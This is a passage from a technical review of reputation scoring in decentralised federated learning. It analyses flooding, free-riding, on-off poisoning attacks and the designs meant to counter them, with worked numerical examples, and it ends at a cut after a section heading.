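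Suppose A's five neighbours sent 18, 20, 20, 22 and 24 messages in the last round. P25 is 20 and σ is about 2.0, so with natural logarithms the margin is 0.75. A neighbour may send up to 35 messages without penalty. At 40 messages the multiplier is 0.85, at 60 it is 0.12, and at 100 it is about 0.001. This penalty increases more gradually at first than the latency penalty.

The margin has a weakness that appears in the second round of a flood. If F sent 100 messages and the others 18, 20, 20 and 22, P25 is still 20, but σ rises to 32 and the margin to 8.2. The flood has widened the margin for everyone, including F, which may now send up to 183 messages without triggering the penalty. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, would be a safer measure of spread. In this example it is 2 both before and after the flood.

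RepuNet has other penalties that may limit the damage. It lowers a neighbour's score further if the neighbour also exceeds the mean count, and again if the neighbour scores low in several rounds. It also smooths scores over up to three earlier rounds and sets a minimum score so that exclusion need not be permanent. Another difficulty is that the formula uses the counts for every pair of nodes. The experiments ran all nodes on one machine, but a deployed node sees only its own traffic, so it would have to use fewer counts or trust other nodes' reports.

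In the flooding tests, also on MNIST, between 30% and 60% of nodes were attackers. When the flood began in round 7, attackers' reputations fell from about 0.98 to between 0.38 and 0.48, while honest nodes stayed near 0.80. RepuNet typically rejects models from nodes with reputations below 0.6, so this threshold separates the two groups.

In four further tests, the flood ran from round 1 to round 10 and every node started with a score of 0.6. By round 6, honest nodes averaged 0.93 to 0.96 and attackers 0.27 to 0.39. However, attackers' scores rose between rounds 2 and 6 in three of the four tests, in one case from 0.30 to 0.39, even though the flood continued. If the flood widened the margin, that would produce such a rise, but the published figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

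The processor figures are much less clear. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues report the change in average CPU use on honest nodes in ten flooding scenarios. It rose in five, by up to 15.1%, and fell in five, by up to 9.9%, with an average change of +1.3%. They conclude that RepuNet reduced or stabilised the load in most cases and improves efficiency under flooding, but the figures don't support a saving. The researchers don't specify the baseline for these changes, and nodes sharing one machine can affect one another's measurements. At most, the results suggest that the load on honest nodes did not change dramatically.

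There is also little reason to expect reputation alone to reduce traffic, because dropping a flooder's model from the average doesn't stop its messages from arriving. DMTT, by Vaishnav and colleagues, more directly limits the reports about network links that its nodes relay to one another. Each node has a forwarding budget for every source and drops any reports beyond it. The design also counts rate violations as evidence against the source. This limits how far a flood can spread, although the first node to receive it still has to handle every message. Their experiments included false reports but no flooding.

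### Reciprocity

Timing and message counts reveal what a neighbour does to A. The mechanism from Purdue also records what the neighbour gives in return. Each node keeps a table with an entry for every other node and updates four quantities each round. For A and another node j, written as fractions, they are:

- Sharing rate, Q: the share of A's requests to j that j answered with a model
- Trustworthiness, T: the share of j's models that survived trimming at A
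- Requesting rate, R: 1 − (j's requests to A / number of rounds)
- Own requesting rate, O: 1 − (A's requests to j / number of rounds)

Despite their names, R and O fall as requests increase. Trimming uses Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several models, to remove a fixed share of the received models. A then averages the remaining models with its own, weighting each by its accuracy on a random part of A's training data.

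Two scores decide which nodes A asks for models and which it serves:

asking score = [γT + (1 − γ)O] × Q

serving score = [βT + (1 − β)R] × Q

Node A asks the nodes with the highest asking scores, up to its requesting capacity. It ranks requesting nodes by serving score and answers as many as its sending capacity allows. Since Q multiplies both scores, a node that never shares has both scores drop to zero, however rarely it asks.

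The following example shows A's table after ten rounds, with γ and β both 0.5. B is cooperative, E is a free-rider and F sends poisoned models.

| Node | A's requests | Models received | Models kept | Requests to A | Asking score | Serving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The serving scores rank the nodes sensibly, but the asking scores would lead A to request a model from F before B, even though A has rejected everything F sent. F scores well because it has received few requests. Trimming can still remove F's model, so the immediate loss is a wasted request. The term O is still useful because it leads A back to nodes it has neglected. Raising γ to 0.7 would put B ahead of F, with scores of 0.48 and 0.24.

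Herath and colleagues tested the mechanism on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, photograph datasets with 10 and 100 classes. They used one network of 20 nodes, 5 of them selfish, and another of 50 nodes, 10 of them selfish. Every node could request eight models per round. Ordinary nodes could send five, while selfish nodes could send between zero and four, a number fixed for each experiment.

Ordinary nodes received more models on average than selfish nodes and reached higher accuracy in every configuration. Selfish nodes did better the more they shared, which is the incentive the mechanism should create. Raising the weight given to trustworthiness from 0 to 0.5 widened the difference in the number of models received. Most of these results appear only as plotted curves. The experiment supports the mechanism as a response to free-riding, but it included no poisoners, so it does not support the paper's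 claim that the mechanism also protects against malicious nodes.

In this set-up, it is also hard to distinguish nodes that are unwilling to share from those that are unable to. The 20 nodes make 160 requests per round, but if selfish nodes send nothing, the other 15 can supply only 75 models. Honest nodes therefore have to refuse many requests, and each refusal lowers their sharing rate at the node that asked. An honest node whose slow connection limits it to sending two models looks the same as a selfish node that chooses to send two. Herath and colleagues present limited capacity as making their design realistic, but their score does not adjust for it.

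Every entry in the table starts at zero, so all asking and serving scores do too. The mechanism can still start because it has no minimum score. A asks the top eight nodes in a list where all are tied, the nodes it asks each serve five requesters from similar lists, and these first exchanges create some positive scores. How well this works depends on how the software breaks ties, which the paper doesn't specify. If every node sorts ties by identity number, the first requests all go to the same few nodes, while random tie-breaking would spread them out.

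The problem is worse for a node that joins after A has eight nodes with positive asking scores. A has no reason to ask the newcomer, whose score is zero, so the newcomer can't raise its sharing rate at A. When the newcomer requests a model, A ranks it with the free-riders. The term O doesn't help, because A multiplies it by the newcomer's sharing rate, which is zero.

A designer could give newcomers some initial credit, such as by defining the sharing rate as (models received + 1) / (requests + 2). An unknown node would start at 0.5, and a free-rider that ignored eight requests would have 0.1. But the free-rider could return under a new identity and get 0.5 again, which is called whitewashing. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* prevents this by starting new participants at zero and resetting negative reputations to zero, so a participant never gains reputation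 by changing identity.

It would be safer to give newcomers a chance to earn credit than to give them credit at the start. *MultirepFL* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University about a system on the Ethereum blockchain, adds a queue mechanism so that nodes with high reputations don't take every place. In the Purdue mechanism, each node could reserve one of its eight requests for a random node outside its top seven. With 20 nodes, a newcomer would get about 1.6 requests per round from the whole network and could start earning a sharing rate. A returning free-rider would get the same number of requests, but would have to answer them to benefit.

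The table is small compared with a model. Herath and colleagues estimate that their system's storage grows only with a node's sending capacity, but a table with an entry for every other node must grow with the size of the network. They compare their system's overhead with that of Chakraborty and Boudguiga's *A Decentralized Federated Learning Using Reputation*, which combines reputation with homomorphic encryption.

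### Slow nodes and malicious nodes

Honest nodes differ widely in speed. *CLIP* (2025) notes that mobile devices vary in computing power and bandwidth, and that the slowest delay the rest. A 45-megabyte model takes 3.6 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second and 36 seconds at 10. If the average latency were 10 seconds, RepuNet would penalise the node on the slower link every round, even if it sent its model immediately.

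Lost messages have a similar effect. When no model arrives, RepuNet halves the neighbour's score for changed parameters as well as its latency score. If all four signals started at 1.0 with equal weight, three missed rounds in a row would reduce their average to 0.56, below the usual cut-off. Blending with past reputation would slow the fall, but A's record would still make a bad connection look like misconduct.

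Wrongly excluding a slow node may remove data unlike any other node's. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that ignoring slow participants can reduce accuracy and let local models drift apart. It also reports that attackers can imitate ordinary slow devices, and describes how to include slow clients while resisting malicious ones as a key unsolved design problem.

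One response to a late model is to continue without it and treat the sender as a dropout. *DisAgg* (2026), a protocol for encrypted aggregation with a server, treats devices on 3G connections this way, which make up a tenth of its simulated network. The server can then set a shorter time limit based on 4G devices, although losing participants can affect accuracy. A DFL node could apply the same rule without changing the neighbour's reputation.

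Another approach is to judge each participant against its own hardware. In *MURIM* (2025), each client declares its resources, and a server checks whether its latency fits the declaration. This protects honest clients with slow machines, but a client could understate its resources and then delay freely. A DFL node could reduce this risk by timing a small test message itself, although that would measure only the speed of the link, not of training.

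DMTT keeps the condition of the link separate from trust in the neighbour. For each link, A updates a reliability estimate p:

new p = (1 − ρ) × p + ρ × ack

Here ack is 1 if communication succeeded and 0 if it failed, and ρ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Five failures in a row reduce p from 1.0 to 0.59. The trust score depends on whether the neighbour's reports about links prove true and whether the neighbour floods others with stale or conflicting reports, so a dropped message does not change it.

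A then ranks its neighbours by a weighted sum:

0.4 × model score + 0.3 × trust + 0.2 × link reliability − 0.1 × communication cost

Five failures therefore lower a neighbour's ranking score by only 0.08, and the score recovers as messages start to get through. A can still choose another neighbour because of a poor link, which is reasonable since A needs models that arrive, but it doesn't record the first neighbour as dishonest. An attacker that drops messages on purpose gets the same leniency, which is acceptable if A never waits long for it.

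Keeping separate scores is not enough if a good score on one measure can offset a bad score on another. Jia and colleagues also separate latency from reputation when choosing training participants, but they combine the scores in a weighted sum, with weights of 0.4 for hardware, 0.2 for spare capacity, 0.1 for low latency and 0.3 for reputation. A powerful, idle, fast machine with zero reputation can therefore score 0.7, while a fully trusted machine rated 0.4 for hardware and 0.5 for both spare capacity and low latency scores 0.61. DMTT avoids this by also requiring a minimum level of trust before including a neighbour's model in the average.

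DMTT's separation is the better design, but its benefit on poor links is unproven. In Vaishnav and colleagues' tests, changing ρ from 0.05 to 0.30 altered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. They explain that their simulation made link quality perfectly observable, so the estimate had no real uncertainty to smooth out. A useful test would include honest nodes with random message loss and slow processors, alongside attackers that imitate them, and report how often each group is excluded.

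## Combining signals into a score that remembers

Measuring a neighbour's model, timing and traffic gives A several scores per round, but A needs a single reputation score to act on. Computing it requires setting how much each signal counts, and how much the latest round counts compared with earlier ones.

### Weighting the signals

With an equal-weight average, a poisoner's good scores for latency and messages offset its low scores for the model itself.

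RepuNet recalculates the weights every round. If m_j is a neighbour's current score on signal j and μ_j is its past average, then:

d_j = |m_j − μ_j|

w_j = d_j / Σ d_k

round score = Σ w_j m_j

A signal that moves away from its usual level therefore gets more weight. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues also logged the weights, shown here in brackets, for the malicious neighbour that began its attack in round 7:

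| Signal | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.84 (0.25) | 0.42 (0.41) | 0.36 (0.43) |
| Parameters changed | 0.79 (0.22) | 0.33 (0.38) | 0.29 (0.39) |
| Latency | 0.91 (0.28) | 0.89 (0.11) | 0.94 (0.10) |
| Messages | 0.86 (0.25) | 0.85 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| **Weighted score** | 0.854 | 0.481 | 0.432 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 0.850 | 0.623 | 0.615 |

With equal weights, the attacker would have stayed above RepuNet's usual cut-off of 0.6 in both rounds. The published weights are less extreme than the formula implies. With the averages of rounds 5 and 6 as the history, the formula would give round 7 weights of 0.46, 0.49, 0.03 and 0.02. RepuNet also sets a minimum for each weight, which probably explains much of the difference.

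The rule gives a signal more weight the more it changes, even when the change is an improvement. Suppose this attacker had sent its models late before round 7, averaging 0.4 for latency, then sent them on time and scored 1.0 once it began poisoning. Latency would have changed the most and received the largest weight. By the formula alone, the attacker would score 0.64 in round 7 and pass. Counting only falls, with d_j = max(μ_j − m_j, 0), would reduce its score to 0.38.

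If no signal has changed, RepuNet assigns random weights. A neighbour whose scores stayed at their round 7 values could then get a combined score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.89. Equal weights would be a better default.

A related problem could affect honest nodes more often. Scores for latency, messages and changed parameters stay at 1.0 within RepuNet's limits, so they may not change for many rounds. Even a tiny change in the similarity score then gives similarity nearly all the weight. If an honest neighbour with unusual data scored 0.55 for similarity and 1.0 for everything else, its combined score would be near 0.55, below the cut-off, although its equal-weight average would be 0.89. The minimum weights reduce this effect, but Marroqui Penalva and colleagues don't report their values.

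Choosing which earlier rounds to compare scores with is also a problem. In the experiments, RepuNet used all earlier rounds if the attack started late, but only round 0 if it started in round 1. A deployed node can't choose this way because it doesn't know when an attack will start. If a neighbour poisons from the beginning, its bad scores become the baseline for its later ones.

A geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, needs no history. For the attacker in the table, it gives 0.85 in round 5, 0.57 in round 7 and 0.54 in round 8. One very low score pulls down the whole result, which helps detect attacks that affect a single signal. But a poor connection could also ruin an honest neighbour's score, so the latency score would need a minimum value.

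*FLARE*, the server-based system, adjusts its weights according to the type of attack it detects and how far training has converged. This could help against known attacks, but misidentifying the attack would distort the weights. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* gives fixed weights to two measures, whether an update passes the filter and by what margin, so it penalises a sender less for an update that narrowly fails than for an extreme one.

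### Exponential averages and Beta scores

One round is weak evidence, because an honest model may look odd by chance. The usual way to add memory is an exponential average, the same smoothing that RepuNet applies to latency:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × round score

With λ = 0.95, the latest round counts for 5% of the score, and each earlier round loses 5% of its weight every round. A needs to store only one number per neighbour. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* starts from 0.95 to favour consistent behaviour over short-term fluctuations. But its formula multiplies 0.95 by 1 − γ, where γ grows during a warm-up period, so the memory gets shorter as training proceeds. If γ reached 0.5, the latest round would count for more than half of the score.

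A Beta score keeps two totals, α for good evidence and β for bad evidence. (This α has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameter.) The reputation is

r = α / (α + β)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed scoring participants in online commerce with a Beta distribution, which describes what an observer should believe about an unknown probability after seeing some successes and failures. An observer who starts with no preference sets α = β = 1, then adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure. The reputation score r is the distribution's mean, α/(α + β), so seven successes and one failure give r = 8/10 = 0.8. Evidence can also be fractional, so the observer could record a score of 0.7 for a training round by adding 0.7 to α and 0.3 to β.

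In its basic form, this model assumes that the probability of good behaviour never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. A neighbour with 25 good rounds followed by 25 bad ones would still score 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor λ, which reduces the weight of old evidence before each update. With λ = 0.9, the same neighbour would score 0.14.

Jia and colleagues use this method in OpenCLAW-Nexus, where the outcome o is 1 if evaluators approve a node's update and 0 if they don't:

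new α = λα + o

new β = λβ + (1 − o)

Once a node has a long record, the Beta score matches an exponential average with the same λ, but the two differ in the early rounds. A newcomer starts at 0.5 with only two units of evidence, so one good result raises its Beta score to 0.67 and one bad result lowers it to 0.33. An exponential average starting at 0.5 would move only to 0.525 or 0.475.

The totals also show how much evidence supports a score. Jia and colleagues measure uncertainty as 1/(α + β). A newcomer with α = β = 1 and a node with α = β = 10 both have a reputation of 0.5, but the newcomer's uncertainty is 0.5 and the other node's is 0.05. OpenCLAW-Nexus excludes nodes with an uncertainty above 0.1 from its most sensitive operations. With λ = 0.95, a node needs 12 results to bring its uncertainty below 0.1.

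Designers must also choose whether the starting evidence fades. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, it stays at one unit on each side, so even a perfect node can't score above 21/22, or about 0.95, when λ = 0.95. A silent node's score drifts back towards 0.5 if A keeps shrinking its old evidence. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, the starting evidence fades with the rest, so a perfect node's score approaches 1.0. Shrinking both totals while a node is silent would leave its score unchanged.

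### How quickly good and bad nodes separate

Jia and colleagues derive the average difference in reputation between honest and Byzantine nodes after T updates:

expected gap = (p_h − p_b) × S / (2λ^T + S), where S = 1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1)

Here p_h is the probability that evaluators approve an honest node's update, and p_b is the same probability for a Byzantine node. S is the evidence collected so far, and 2λ^T is what remains of the starting evidence. With λ = 0.95, the gap reaches 87% of its final size, p_h − p_b, after 10 updates.

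If evaluators reach the wrong verdict in a fraction η of cases, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2η of its original size. Jia and colleagues put η at no more than 0.169 for their system, which would leave at least 66% of the gap. The derivation assumes that both probabilities stay constant, so it doesn't apply to an attacker that changes its behaviour. Jia and colleagues describe the result as a guide to intuition.

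Their measurements don't match the formula closely. Separation took about 50 rounds, but each round used only half of the nodes available for training, so an average node may have had about 25 updates by then. The formula also describes averages, while individual scores fluctuate and can overlap for longer.

The final scores are harder to explain. The unreliable nodes submitted bad updates 40% of the time, so their scores should have settled near 0.60 with perfect evaluators and 0.57 with the estimated error rate. Jia and colleagues report scores below 0.40. The evaluators may have rejected many of these nodes' sound updates as well, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

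### How long to remember

λ sets the maximum amount of evidence that can build up about a node. If each round adds one unit and keeps a fraction λ of the old total, the total levels off at 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.95, the limit is 20 units, however long the node has behaved well.

If a long-trusted neighbour with 20 units of good evidence and almost no bad evidence starts behaving badly in every round, its reputation after n bad rounds is λ^n. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the score for an honest node that has an 80% chance of passing A's tests in each round.

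| λ | Maximum evidence | Bad rounds to fall below 0.5 | Bad rounds to fall below 0.3 | Fluctuation of an honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 12 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 24 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 120 | 0.03 |

A short memory reveals a change sooner but makes honest nodes' scores unstable. At λ = 0.80, the honest node's average of 0.8 is only one and a half standard deviations above a cut-off of 0.6, so its score would often fall below the cut-off by chance. At λ = 0.95, the average is three standard deviations above the cut-off, but the trusted node that turns bad stays above 0.5 for 13 rounds, which is most of a 20-round run like RepuNet's.

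Jia and colleagues found that 0.95 gave the best balance between speed and stability in runs of 100 rounds. Their test used nodes that were unreliable at a constant rate, which favours a long memory. A test with nodes that turned bad halfway through might have favoured a lower value.

*Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) reports much faster results. Its participants judge one another by the quality of their gradients (the directions in which training would change the model). The protocol took at most two rounds to remove participants that changed their behaviour, which made up 10% to 40% of the network. Removing nodes this quickly can also remove honest ones. If a rule removed any node that failed two tests in a row, an honest node with a 10% chance of failing each test would have about a one-in-six chance of removal within 20 rounds.

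### Starting values

Initial reputation scores vary widely across published systems. The Purdue mechanism and the co-utility scheme start at zero, OpenCLAW-Nexus at 0.5, and RepuNet's early flooding tests at 0.6. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), which relies on a server, starts every participant at 1.0.

The effect of a starting score depends on the cut-off and the memory. RepuNet starts newcomers at 0.6, which is also its usual cut-off, so A accepts a newcomer's model at first but can reject it after one bad round. A newcomer starting at 0.5 would need one good round to reach the same cut-off under the Beta score, or five perfect rounds under an exponential average with λ = 0.95. During this time, A can still measure the newcomer's models without averaging them into its own.

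Starting at 1.0 is the riskiest choice with an exponential average, because it gives a new node the same standing as one with a perfect record and makes returning under a new identity more attractive. A Beta score can start high with less risk if it starts with little evidence. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, a new node has a reputation of 0.67, but one bad result reduces it to about 0.49 at λ = 0.95.

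Jia and colleagues found that a starting reputation of 0.5 was close to the best in their tests. They use reputation as a weight, so a newcomer has about 59% of the influence of a proven node with a score of 0.85 and the same amount of data. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* also starts at 0.5, but it counts all updates equally at first and gradually gives scores more influence during a warm-up. This makes the starting value less important, but the system depends more on its filter in those rounds.

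### On-off attacks and spending a reputation

In an on-off attack, the attacker alternates between good and bad behaviour to keep an acceptable reputation. If A discounts good and bad rounds at the same rate, a neighbour's long-run reputation is its share of good rounds. With a cut-off of 0.6, an attacker can therefore misbehave in almost 40% of rounds indefinitely. At λ = 0.95, an attacker that poisons every third round keeps a reputation between 0.65 and 0.68.

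Graded round scores make this easier, because a bad round doesn't count as zero. The attacker in RepuNet's log scored 0.854 before its attack and 0.481 in the first round of the attack. If it poisoned every second round and kept getting these scores, its average would be 0.67, still above the cut-off.

An attacker can also behave well for a long time and then exploit the reputation it has built. Jøsang and Ismail describe an attempt by three men to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. In DFL, an attacker with a reputation of 1.0 and λ = 0.95 could get ten poisoned models past a cut-off of 0.6 if A checks its reputation before adding the latest result. Forgetting limits how much a long good record helps, since evidence can't exceed 20 units. An attacker with only ten good rounds would fall below 0.5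 after seven bad ones, compared with 14 for one with a very long record.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy would delay detection, but they leave its analysis to future work. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested intermittent poisoning, with 30% of nodes attacking every second or third round. RepuNet changed the F1 score by −0.004 in one case and +0.005 in the other. They conclude that nodes can regain influence too quickly and suggest stricter penalties based on memory. In a flooding test with attacks every second round, attackers also recovered part of their reputation between bursts.

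However, the poisoning result doesn't show that RepuNet failed. Without reputation, F1 was about 0.68 in both intermittent cases, compared with 0.36 under continuous poisoning. RepuNet reached only 0.68 under continuous poisoning, so the intermittent attacks probably did little damage for it to repair. The comparison also used the round 8 score with RepuNet but the round 11 score without it. If the attacks began in round 7, as in the main scenario, only one had happened by round 8. A useful test would need an intermittent attack that clearly harms an undefended network.

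*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* reports a longer run. Attackers reversed their gradients from round 10, and their scores fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest participants' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers partly recovered around rounds 40 to 50 by behaving honestly. The paper argues that its exponential average, with λ = 0.9, prevents rapid recovery. But an average with a single λ rises as quickly as it falls. Six perfect rounds would raise an attacker's score from 0.3 to above 0.6.

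Vaishnav and colleagues penalise uncertainty to limit the influence of nodes that alternate between true and false reports about links. They calculate U, the standard deviation of the Beta distribution, and multiply reputation by exp(−η × max(0, U − τ)), where η sets the strength of the penalty and τ is the uncertainty above which it applies. They argue that an alternating node's reputation remains uncertain, so the node has little influence.

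This is only partly true, because U also falls as evidence accumulates. At 20 units, a node with equal good and bad evidence has a U of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a newcomer. Halving the first node's trust would require η above 6, even with τ = 0, and that would cut a newcomer's trust from 0.5 to about 0.08. DMTT defends more directly by weighting different kinds of good and bad evidence separately, so a designer can make a false report count for more than a true one.

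*FLARE* tries to catch intermittent attackers by penalising clients that rarely participate or whose response times vary widely. An attacker that always participates and responds on time would avoid this penalty, however often it switched between sending good and bad models.

### Losing reputation faster than gaining it

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), addressed on-off behaviour in decentralised networks well before DFL. Their trust value combines the latest rating R, an average of past ratings H, and the difference between them:

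trust = aR + bH + g(R − H)

The factor g is small when R is above H and larger when R is below it, so a fall counts more than a rise. The paper recommends a g above b for falls, but its experiments set g to 0.2 and b to at least 0.8. With a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and g = 0.2, a node that drops from 0.9 to 0.1 still has a trust value of 0.58. Raising g to 0.9 would reduce that value to 0.02.

They also suggest weighting each past rating by its inverse, which gives the harmonic mean. Nine ratings of 1.0 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.91 but a harmonic mean of 0.53. One bad round therefore has a lasting effect, even if it was a mistake.

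Srivatsa and colleagues simulated attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every 10 time units. They measured an attacker's loss as the average amount by which its good behaviour exceeded the trust it received. With memories of 5, 10 and 15 units, the losses were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. An attacker that knows the length of the memory can keep its loss low by switching at the same interval. To remember longer without storing every rating, a node can keep recent ratings separately and combine older ones into progressively longer periods, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods.

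A simpler option is to count each bad result k times. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analyses this rule for AI agents that report one another's violations. If a fraction p of an agent's reports are false, its reputation settles at

(1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

The same formula applies to a DFL node that fails a fraction p of its tests:

| Share of rounds failed | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
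| 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, raising k from 1 to 3 reduces the share of rounds in which an attacker can misbehave from 40% to 18%. But the formula treats all failures alike, so an honest neighbour whose unusual data makes it fail 20% of its tests would also fall below the cut-off.

An exponential average has the same trade-off if it uses a different λ for rises and falls. With λ at 0.95 for rises and 0.7 for falls, a neighbour with a perfect reputation drops to 0.49 after two bad rounds and needs five good ones to get back above 0.6. An honest neighbour that fails one test in ten would average exactly 0.6, so it would spend much of its time excluded.

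*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* also considers a penalty that increases with each offence. Under this rule, an agent that offends at any constant rate eventually loses its reputation, so an on-off attack can't continue forever. In DFL, where tests sometimes reject honest models, every honest node would eventually lose its reputation too. The penalty therefore suits only offences that A can establish with near certainty, such as signing two contradictory messages.

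*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* uses asymmetric averaging between training tasks. A participant's reputation moves quickly towards its latest result if that result is below the network's average reputation, and more slowly if it is above. Because some participants will always be below average, the faster rate can apply to honest ones even when nobody attacks. The co-utility scheme shows a similar asymmetry in a 500-round training simulation reported in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*. A participant that turned bad reached the average reputation of bad participants around round 260, while one that reformed reached the average of good ones around round 360.

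An on-off attacker can exploit any mechanism that lets participants recover a good reputation. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, show this for existing recovery schemes and propose one that tries to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malicious behaviour. They tested it in a simulated wireless sensor network.

Another approach is to penalise only failures beyond the normal rate. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which studies AI agents that trade in a marketplace, finds that a flat penalty severe enough to deter liars also harms honest sellers who receive mistaken complaints. It proposes ignoring complaints up to about the rate an honest seller would expect, and penalising the excess more heavily when the seller has a high reputation. The heavier penalty would discourage attackers from building a reputation and then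 exploiting it. In DFL, however, the normal failure rate depends on how much two nodes' data differ, so A would need a separate estimate for each neighbour. An attacker could raise A's estimate of its normal rate by failing often from the start.

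## Acting on the score: weighting, exclusion and return

Once A has a score for each neighbour, it can respond to a low one in four ways, listed here from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the neighbour's model less weight | Moderate errors in the model | Very large values, excess traffic, free-riding |
| Leave the model out for a round | Direct poisoning by that neighbour | Excess traffic, free-riding |
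| Stop asking for the model | Direct poisoning, and time spent on waiting and testing | Free-riding; A also gets no new evidence about the model |
| Stop serving the neighbour | Free-riding | Poisoning, unless A also leaves the model out |

When A refuses to send its model to a suspected poisoner, it also withholds information the poisoner could use to work out how far it can deviate unnoticed. But this response does the most harm to an honest neighbour that A has misjudged.

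### Weighted averaging and clipping

A reputation-weighted average that includes A's own model is:

new model of A = ω × θ_A + (1 − ω) × Σ r_j θ_j / Σ r_j

Here θ_A is A's model after local training, ω is the weight A gives it, and r_j is the reputation of neighbour j. With ω fixed at 0.5, the neighbours' models together never outweigh A's own. A could instead treat itself as one more node with a reputation of 1, but with five neighbours whose reputations are 0.9, its own model would get only 18% of the weight.

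Jia and colleagues multiply each reputation by the amount of data used to train the model. This is risky if nodes report their own data sizes. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) consider such reports hard to verify and weight models by reputation alone.

Suppose four neighbours each have a reputation of 0.9 and an attacker, F, has 0.3. F has 0.3/3.9, or 7.7%, of the neighbours' total weight. If F claimed ten times as much data as each of the others under Jia and colleagues' formula, its share would rise to 45%.

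F can ruin the average even with a weight of 7.7%. With ω = 0.5, F has 3.8% of the weight in A's new model, and it would only have to send 258 to do the same damage as it did by sending 60 in the first example.

Jia and colleagues keep every update and rely on reputation to reduce the influence of bad ones. They argue that the weighted average approaches the average over honest nodes alone, but this requires attackers' reputations to fall to zero. If good nodes had reputations of 0.85 and the unreliable fifth of nodes had 0.40, close to the values they report, the unreliable nodes would still have about a tenth of the weight. The network votes on each new model and can reject a ruined average, but that round's training is then wasted.

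A therefore has to limit what each model can do before averaging. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, do this by clipping the difference between each received model and A's own:

new model of A = Σ w_j × (θ_A + clip(θ_j − θ_A, τ))

The sum includes A itself, and the weights w_j add up to 1. If a difference is longer than τ, the clip function shortens it to τ, so neighbour j can move A's model by at most w_j × τ, whatever it sends. With τ = 0.2, F could move the parameter by less than 0.01.

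The threshold τ is hard to choose. The value in He and colleagues' theory depends on the distances to honest neighbours and the weight of the attackers, so to use it A would have to know which neighbours are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) therefore calls it an oracle threshold. He and colleagues also offer a practical rule based on the distances to A's closest neighbours, which worked well throughout their experiments.

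The analysis shows that attackers' influence depends on how much weight honest nodes give them, not on how many attackers there are. Reputation can reduce that weight, and clipping limits the damage the remaining weight can do.

### Thresholds and return

RepuNet rejects a neighbour's model if its reputation is below 0.6 and otherwise weights the model by reputation. Accepted reputations range only from 0.6 to 1.0, so reputation affects a model's weight mainly through the cut-off. If a node has three other neighbours at 0.9, a neighbour at 0.61 gets 18% of the neighbours' total weight, while one at 0.59 gets none. Weighting accepted models by reputation minus 0.6 would avoid this jump, giving the neighbour at 0.61 about 1%.

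In RepuNet, A stays connected to an excluded neighbour. It still receives the neighbour's model and scores it every round, so the neighbour can return once its reputation recovers. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues chose this to avoid permanent penalties for temporary faults, but A spends bandwidth and processing time on models it won't use. A neighbour whose score stays close to 0.6 could also be excluded and readmitted every few rounds. A higher threshold for return, such as 0.7, would make this happen less often.

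The right threshold depends on the data. In tests of *MURIM* with IID data, every threshold removed all the dishonest clients and no honest ones. With non-IID data, low thresholds let some dishonest clients stay, while very strict ones removed honest clients and lowered accuracy.

Abed and colleagues match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Their system permanently removes a node only for a violation that can be proved from records on a ledger, such as submitting a copy of another node's update. An update that merely looks unusual lowers the node's reputation, and the system suspends the node if its reputation falls below 0.1. Successive suspensions last 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, and the node returns each time with the starting reputation of 0.5.

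Each rejected update changes a node's reputation from R to 0.9R − 0.1, so three rejections in a row are enough to suspend a node that has just returned. A node that fails every test can take part in only nine of the first 44 rounds after scoring begins. An honest node that has one unlucky run of rejections misses five rounds.

In tests with non-IID medical images, this approach suspended 4 of 80 honest nodes, while two older ledger-based systems excluded 25 and 42. But it caught only 8 of 20 attackers, while the other two each caught 12. An attacker that avoids suspension still has to pass a test every round, so failing to suspend it does less harm than permanently losing an honest node's data.

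A DFL node could apply the same suspensions using only a local counter. It would need proof, such as contradictory signed messages, to exclude a neighbour permanently, and the ban would last only as long as the neighbour kept its identity.

### DMTT's three gates

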